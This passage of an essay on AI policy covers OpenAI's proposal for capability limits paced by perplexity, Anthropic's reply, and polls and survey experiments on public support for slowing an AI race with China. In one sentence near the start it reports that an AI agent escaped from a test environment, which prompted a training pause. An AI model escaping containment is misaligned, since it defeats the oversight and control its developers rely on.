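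OpenAI proposes that companies agree on limits that loosen as safety methods improve, and that each company show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that a cautious company does not fall behind.

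The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

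Four days later, Anthropic's chief scientist replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but wrote that perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for them. Perplexity does not measure reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable.

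An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic made both companies less secretive, though neither has yet accepted a limit. The evidence for this is stronger than a coincidence of dates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures in November although they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the explanation that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this disadvantage, and the quoted passage links to Amodei's essay. Kaplan then wrote that Anthropic was responding in kind.

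The proposal also focuses more on companies than on countries. It addresses the fear that AI will escape human control, but it gives China no assurance about what the United States would do with a superintelligence that stayed within the limits.

### What the polls measure

Many Americans say they would like AI development to slow down. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which about 60 percent supported a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and a 2025 poll in which 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The 2025 poll covered 2,000 adults and came from the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for such a ban and employs two of Roussel's co-authors.

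The 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll that they treat as confirming the 64 percent does not confirm it. It found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. A person can agree with that and still want the United States to build superintelligence first, as Aschenbrenner does. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) is closer to the question because it found broad unease about the pace, but it does not mention a ban or a rival.

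The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, did ask about the race in a June 2024 poll. It asked roughly 1,000 Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution. But the question described caution as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China also had a reason to choose it.

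These polls show that a politician could slow AI development without defying public opinion. But they provide very little evidence of whether the self-defeat argument persuades people, because someone who has never thought about preventive war may want a slowdown to protect their job or because they distrust technology companies.

### What changes people's minds

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the opinions people already had. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and gave randomly chosen groups different messages about an AI arms race with China. One appealed to national pride, another appealed to common humanity, and a third warned that the two countries might deploy military systems they did not understand, leading to accidents and rapid escalation. A control group read no extra argument.

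They then asked everyone whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. People who had read the warning agreed more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups agreed about equally with both. This experiment is the closest of these to the self-defeat argument, but its warning was about accidents, not about a decisive advantage giving China a reason to attack.

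Messages about a rival can also push people the other way. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz reported survey experiments in which Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they thought other countries or armed groups were developing them. Campaigners who warn about the race may therefore increase some listeners' support for joining it.

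Warnings about extinction have more limited effects. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants to weigh catastrophe against losing to China.

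Experts are harder to persuade. A 2022 forecasting tournament rewarded 169 specialists and experienced forecasters for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported that months of discussion produced little agreement. The typical AI specialist still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the estimate of the typical superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting events.

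The same research group then tried a smaller, more intensive exchange. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 sceptics and had them look for the evidence that would most change their minds. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Learning the answer to the best single question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

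These experts were arguing about whether AI is dangerous. An internal critique tries to avoid that argument by starting from what the listener already believes. Research on political persuasion gives some reason to think this helps. *From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading an appeal to patriotism than after reading an appeal to fairness. But that message appealed to readers' values without telling them that their own beliefs led to an unwelcome conclusion, as an internal critique does, and being told this may make people defensive.

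None of these studies tested the self-defeat argument. To test it directly, researchers would recruit people who believe that superintelligence would win wars and that the United States should build it first. One group would read that such power gives China a reason to attack, another would read an ordinary warning about AI accidents, and a third would read something unrelated. The researchers would then ask whether participants supported racing and whether they supported a verified agreement with China. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in support, they would need about 1,570 people in each group. They should also ask whether participants still believed that superintelligence would win wars, because some may respond to the argument by giving up that belief but still want to race for other reasons.
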